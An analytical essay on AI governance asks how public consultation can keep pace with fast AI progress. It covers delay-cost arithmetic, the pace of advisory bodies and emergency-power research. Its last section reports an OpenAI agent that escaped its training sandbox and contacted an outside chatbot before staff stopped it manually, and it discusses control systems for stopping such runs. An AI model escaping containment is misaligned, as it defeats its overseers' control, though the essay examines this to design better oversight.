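AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones.) If he is right, a year of delay will do more harm next year than it does now.

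The UN's scientific panel warned in its preliminary report in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

David Collingridge described the problem behind this warning, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Decades later the congestion and deaths were obvious, but by then whole cities had grown up around roads.

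Rivalry makes delay even riskier, because a consultation slows down only the country or company that holds it. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, which suggests they do not expect any lab to slow down alone. A government that consults for a year may therefore receive excellent advice about models that nobody uses any more, and by then less careful rivals may have done something irreversible.

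#### How far the argument goes

The trend is less certain than a single figure makes it seem. In January, METR (2026) warned that the trend in an earlier version of the measure depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its original data, published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, which would make a tenfold increase take almost two years.

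Time horizon is also a poor measure of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore need not make a model ten times as dangerous, though it could increase the danger by more than that if the model can now finish an attack it previously had to abandon.

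Test results for AI models go out of date much faster than judgements about acceptable risk. A finding that the best model cannot break into a hospital's network may be wrong within three months. A judgement about how many delayed operations are as bad as six months without a useful product should last for years, because people's priorities change more slowly than software. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason to leave testing to people who can repeat it every week, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk.

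Outsiders also have trouble checking how urgent the situation is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which may well be true. But it is awkward to tell the public that there is no time to consult them when most of the evidence for that claim is confidential.

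Urgency is not automatically a reason to let the labs decide, either. Mowshowitz thinks time is running out, and he lists stopping the labs as one way to avoid disaster. A legislature that agreed with him could pass a temporary ban in a week without leaving the decision to insiders.

### What a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows when consulting is worth the wait. Suppose officials who decide today about an AI system have a 30 per cent chance of making the wrong decision, and three months of consultation would cut that to 20 per cent. If a wrong decision costs 100, in whatever units the officials use, consulting saves 10 on average. They then compare that gain with the cost of waiting:

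| Cost of an error | Cost of delay per month | Gain from consulting | Cost of three months' delay | Worth consulting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 12 | No |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 | No |

In the last row, the officials can reverse their decision, so a mistake does only 20 units of harm and consultation can prevent much less harm. If a mistake does 100 units of harm, consultation breaks even when each month of delay does about 3.3.

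The table compares only full consultation with none, but officials may learn most of what they need early on. Urgency would then be a reason to shorten the consultation rather than skip it. Suppose the first month cuts the chance of error from 30 per cent to 24, the second to 21 and the third to 20. If an error does 100 units of harm, those months prevent an average of 6, 3 and 1 units. If each month of delay does 2 units of harm, the officials should stop after two months. If it does 4, they should stop after one, which still results in 2 units less harm than consulting nobody.

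The effect of delay also depends on whether the product stays on sale during the discussion. A harmful product that stays on sale continues to do harm. The government can suspend sales first, as Cambridge's council suspended the riskier genetic experiments while its review board worked, but then people go without the product's benefits until the discussion ends. A suspension makes sense when the likely harm is greater than those benefits, and it also gives the company a reason to answer questions promptly.

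A lab's estimate of the loss from waiting is likely to be higher than the loss to the public. Suppose the lab estimates a loss of 4 units a month, but 3 of those are sales that would go to a competitor with a similar product. The public then loses only 1 unit a month, or 3 units over a three-month consultation, so the consultation is worth having. The public's loss may be larger if the competitor is more careless, because customers who switch to it may create new risks.

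None of these figures is easy to measure. The most doubtful is probably the fall in the chance of error, which could be close to zero if the people consulted know only what the officials have already told them.

### How long real processes take

The scientific bodies that advise governments on other global problems are much too slow for AI. Oweke reports that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, spends six to seven years on each round of assessment, and that its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, spends about three. Much of that time goes to repeated review of the drafts, which makes the reports more reliable. But Oweke adds that getting governments to approve the climate reports has become harder as the subject has become more political.

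The UN's AI panel reports every year. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report less than four months later. Between annual reports it can issue briefs on particular subjects, but the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

| Process | Time | Breadth | Growth in AI task length over that time, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate assessment (IPCC) | Six to seven years | Hundreds of scientists, with review by governments | At least a millionfold |
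| Biodiversity assessment (IPBES) | About three years | Similar, on a smaller scale | About a thousandfold |
| UN AI panel's annual report | One year | 40 experts, independent of governments | About tenfold |
| EU code of practice | Just over nine months | About 1,000 participants, with 13 experts in charge of the drafting | About sixfold |

The millionfold figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It implies models that could finish tasks taking one person some 14,000 years, and the trend will probably change long before then. But a six-year cycle would be too slow even with far less progress. A report finished at the end of 2020 would have covered GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could write fluent paragraphs but not reliably do arithmetic.

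Climate scientists can take longer because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same while they write. The AI panel has chosen speed, and it used its first brief, in the less reviewed format, for the loss of control over AI. That may have been the right choice if the danger is close, but it means that the panel gave lighter review to one of the subjects on which experts disagree most.

#### The EU code of practice

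The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best test so far of whether a broad group can quickly write detailed rules for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, and the code explains how they can meet those duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

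The European Commission opened the process on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, chaired one of the groups. The experts published three drafts and collected comments on each. Participants had about two weeks to respond to the first.

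The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. The delay probably did little damage, because the companies' duties still began on 2 August as planned and the Commission could not fine them until a year later. It did leave the companies about three weeks to study the final text instead of three months.

Both industry and civil society were dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. More than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on applying parts of the Act itself. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that AI companies had privileged access to the drafters, and organisations of writers and artists thought the code protected copyright poorly.

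The complaints from both sides could all be justified, so they don't show that the process was balanced, though officials sometimes read such complaints that way. The companies objected mostly to what the rules required, while the campaigners objected partly to who had been heard. Giving everyone a fair hearing is hard with 1,000 participants. If each of them spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take about 83 hours. The drafters inevitably spent more time with some people than with others, and companies had the staff and technical knowledge to be useful to them.

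Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, and it appeared before the duties took effect. This is decent evidence that a large group can produce usable rules in under a year if a small group does the drafting. It is weaker evidence that the 1,000 participants improved the text, since nobody knows what the 13 experts would have written on their own.

### Emergencies and the concentration of power

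Cremer and Kemp worry that once people accept that a threat is urgent, governments will respond with a "Stomp Reflex", taking emergency powers that are meant to protect existing institutions but end up weakening them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on a secret interpretation of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress did not end that programme until 2015, 14 years after the act became law.

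Cremer and Kemp also point to nuclear weapons. Because a missile attack would leave only minutes to respond, the United States gave one person, the president, the authority to launch. They think this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. Fear of human extinction could justify even more extreme powers. They also cite disaster research suggesting that panic among officials is a more realistic danger than panic among crowds.

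#### Do emergency powers cost lives?

Cremer and Kemp support this with a study of natural disasters, a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, more people died when the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021), which appears to be the published version, does link emergency provisions to deaths, but it measures something different from what they describe.

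Bjørnskov and Voigt studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the emergency powers it gives the executive to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. They compared these scores with the number of deaths, allowing for how many people the disaster affected and factors such as population, income and type of government.

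Bjørnskov and Voigt's main estimate is that a country with the highest possible score would have more than twice as many deaths as a similar country with the lowest. Few countries differ by that much. A more typical difference, one standard deviation, goes with about 16 per cent more deaths. When they examined each power separately, only the power to suspend rights was clearly linked to deaths.

The scores therefore describe the powers that constitutions grant, whether or not anyone uses them. Bjørnskov and Voigt also checked whether declaring an emergency mattered and found no significant difference, though these estimates were imprecise. This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp's description. If the use of these powers caused deaths, deaths should have been higher where governments had declared emergencies.

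Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power and neglect the rescue. They found that countries with more disasters do not tend to have more permissive constitutions, which rules out disaster frequency as an alternative explanation. But constitutions seldom change, so the study mostly compares one country with another, and a country that lets its government suspend rights easily may also have worse hospitals or building inspectors.

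Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that emergency powers save lives, which is the usual reason governments give for needing them. But the comparison with AI is limited. Rescuing people from a flood depends on the cooperation of thousands of citizens, who may cooperate less if the government has censored the news, whereas stopping a dangerous training run may depend on a few engineers at one company.

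Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens approve each recommendation. Waiting for that approval would delay a plan for worldwide surveillance, as they intend, but also a harmless precaution such as a rule that labs must report escapes. It would make more sense to reserve the slower procedure for measures that take away people's freedoms or would be hard to repeal.

### Ways to loosen the trade-off

#### Agree the rules before the emergency

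People can spend a year debating a rule that an official then applies in a minute. Most countries already do something similar by putting emergency provisions in their constitutions. Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, reports that about 70 per cent of countries had explicit provisions of this kind at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 per cent by 2000. He suggests that they could protect politicians and citizens from their own urge to take any action at all after a disaster.

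An equivalent rule for AI might require a company whose model reaches the internet without permission to stop it, tell a named regulator within a day, and not restart it until somebody outside the company agrees. Labs have begun to write their own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the run is safe, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that as a distant goal. The public could debate such a rule in advance, but so far OpenAI has written it alone.

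Governments do not always obey the legal limits on emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were unusually common among democracies during the pandemic. Unlawful behaviour was more likely where emergency provisions were more permissive, so giving leaders more legal discretion did not keep them within the law.

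A narrow emergency rule may not cover the emergency that happens, while a broad one is easy to abuse. One compromise is to let officials act on a wide range of dangers but give them only a few powers, for instance to halt or slow an AI system but not to censor reports about it. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend something similar for natural disasters, with as little power to suspend rights as possible. Letting officials act on many kinds of danger still carries some risk, since they also found that human rights suffered more in countries where governments could easily declare an emergency.

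#### Delegate now, review later

Another method is to let one person act at once and have others review the decision afterwards. For example, a regulator could suspend a model for 14 days without anyone's approval, and the suspension would then end unless a legislature or court extended it.

The outcome when reviewers do nothing is critical. Under American law, a president can renew a national emergency each year, and it continues unless Congress ends it, which usually takes enough votes to override a veto. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept it going for more than four decades. If each renewal had needed Congress's approval, somebody would have had to defend the emergency regularly.

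Leaders in a hurry may skip an approval they are required to get in advance. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations of emergency were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, though this may only be because a longer procedure gives governments more rules to break. Even so, automatic expiry has an advantage, because a leader who ignores the review loses the power. Expiry cannot help much when the first decision does permanent damage, so it suits an order to suspend a model better than permission to release one.

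#### Keep people ready

Much of a citizens' panel's time goes on choosing members, finding experts and learning the basics. A standing panel does this once. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council, whose members are chosen by lot and select topics for larger temporary assemblies. A similar body for AI could spend its first months learning how models work and how labs test them, and then answer an urgent question within days.

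But the longer the panel's members serve, the more they will resemble insiders. Companies will learn their names, invite them to visit and discover which arguments they like. Replacing a third of the panel every six months would limit this, but it would also mean constantly teaching newcomers.

AI agents might make consultation even faster. Anthis and colleagues point out that earlier AI tools for public discussion could summarise opinions or mediate between them, but a person still had to supply each contribution when it was needed. An agent that had already interviewed its owner could speak for her overnight. But it might misjudge her views on an emergency she had never imagined, and mistakes would matter most in an emergency.

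#### Consult first where mistakes are permanent

Collingridge answered his own dilemma by preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, since nobody can foresee everything a technology will do. For AI, this means using the time available for consultation on irreversible choices. A company can withdraw a model within minutes if it keeps the model on its own computers, but it can never recall all the copies once it has let anyone download the model.

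Making a decision reversible is sometimes better than consulting on it. In the earlier example, deciding at once had an expected loss of 30, from a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. Three months of consultation, at 2 a month, brought the total to 26. Suppose the company could instead release the model to a limited group of users, which would reduce the loss from a mistake to 20 but add a certain loss of 3. The expected loss would then be 0.3 × 20 + 3, or 9, even though the officials were just as likely to be wrong.

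That works only if somebody can reverse the decision. A hospital that has dismissed its booking clerks because an AI agent does their work can't easily switch the agent off a year later, even if the lab can. A reversible decision may therefore become permanent as people come to depend on it, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A review date would help if it came before the clerks had left.

### When there are only seconds

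Some decisions leave no time for consultation. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of the closed environment where the company was training it and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually.

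The company now has a central system for stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system fails. If it had been working in September, and the employee had decided to stop the run as soon as she acknowledged the alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem, because the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene.

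People can debate the rule that the employee follows months before an alarm, though nobody could hold a public debate in 35 seconds or 16 minutes. Suppose that stopping a run by mistake wastes $1 million of computing, while failing to stop a real escape does $200 million of damage. She should then stop the run whenever she thinks the chance of a real escape is above 0.5 per cent. Most of her stops may be false alarms, so she needs to know beforehand that nobody will punish her for them. If outsiders think the damage would be ten times as great, they can argue for a threshold of 0.05 per cent.

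They can also argue about who should have the power to stop a system. Stan describes two bills in Congress, one that would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system and another that would leave that decision to the companies. A company might hesitate to halt its own product, while an official might be tempted to shut down a service that her critics use. It may be reasonable to give both the power if the law limits the official to specified dangers and a court reviews each order soon afterwards.

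If several people can each stop an AI system independently, they will stop it too often, for the same reason that vetoes block too many good proposals. Unnecessary stops matter less here, because engineers who save their work regularly can restart a training run and lose only a few hours. By contrast, one person's mistake in launching a missile would be final. Delegating the power to stop an AI system is therefore much less dangerous than delegating the power to release one.

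The decision to restart is rarely as urgent as the decision to pause. After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Those eleven days would have been too short to convene a citizens' assembly, but a standing panel could have used them to question the engineers and publish its view on what the company should fix first.
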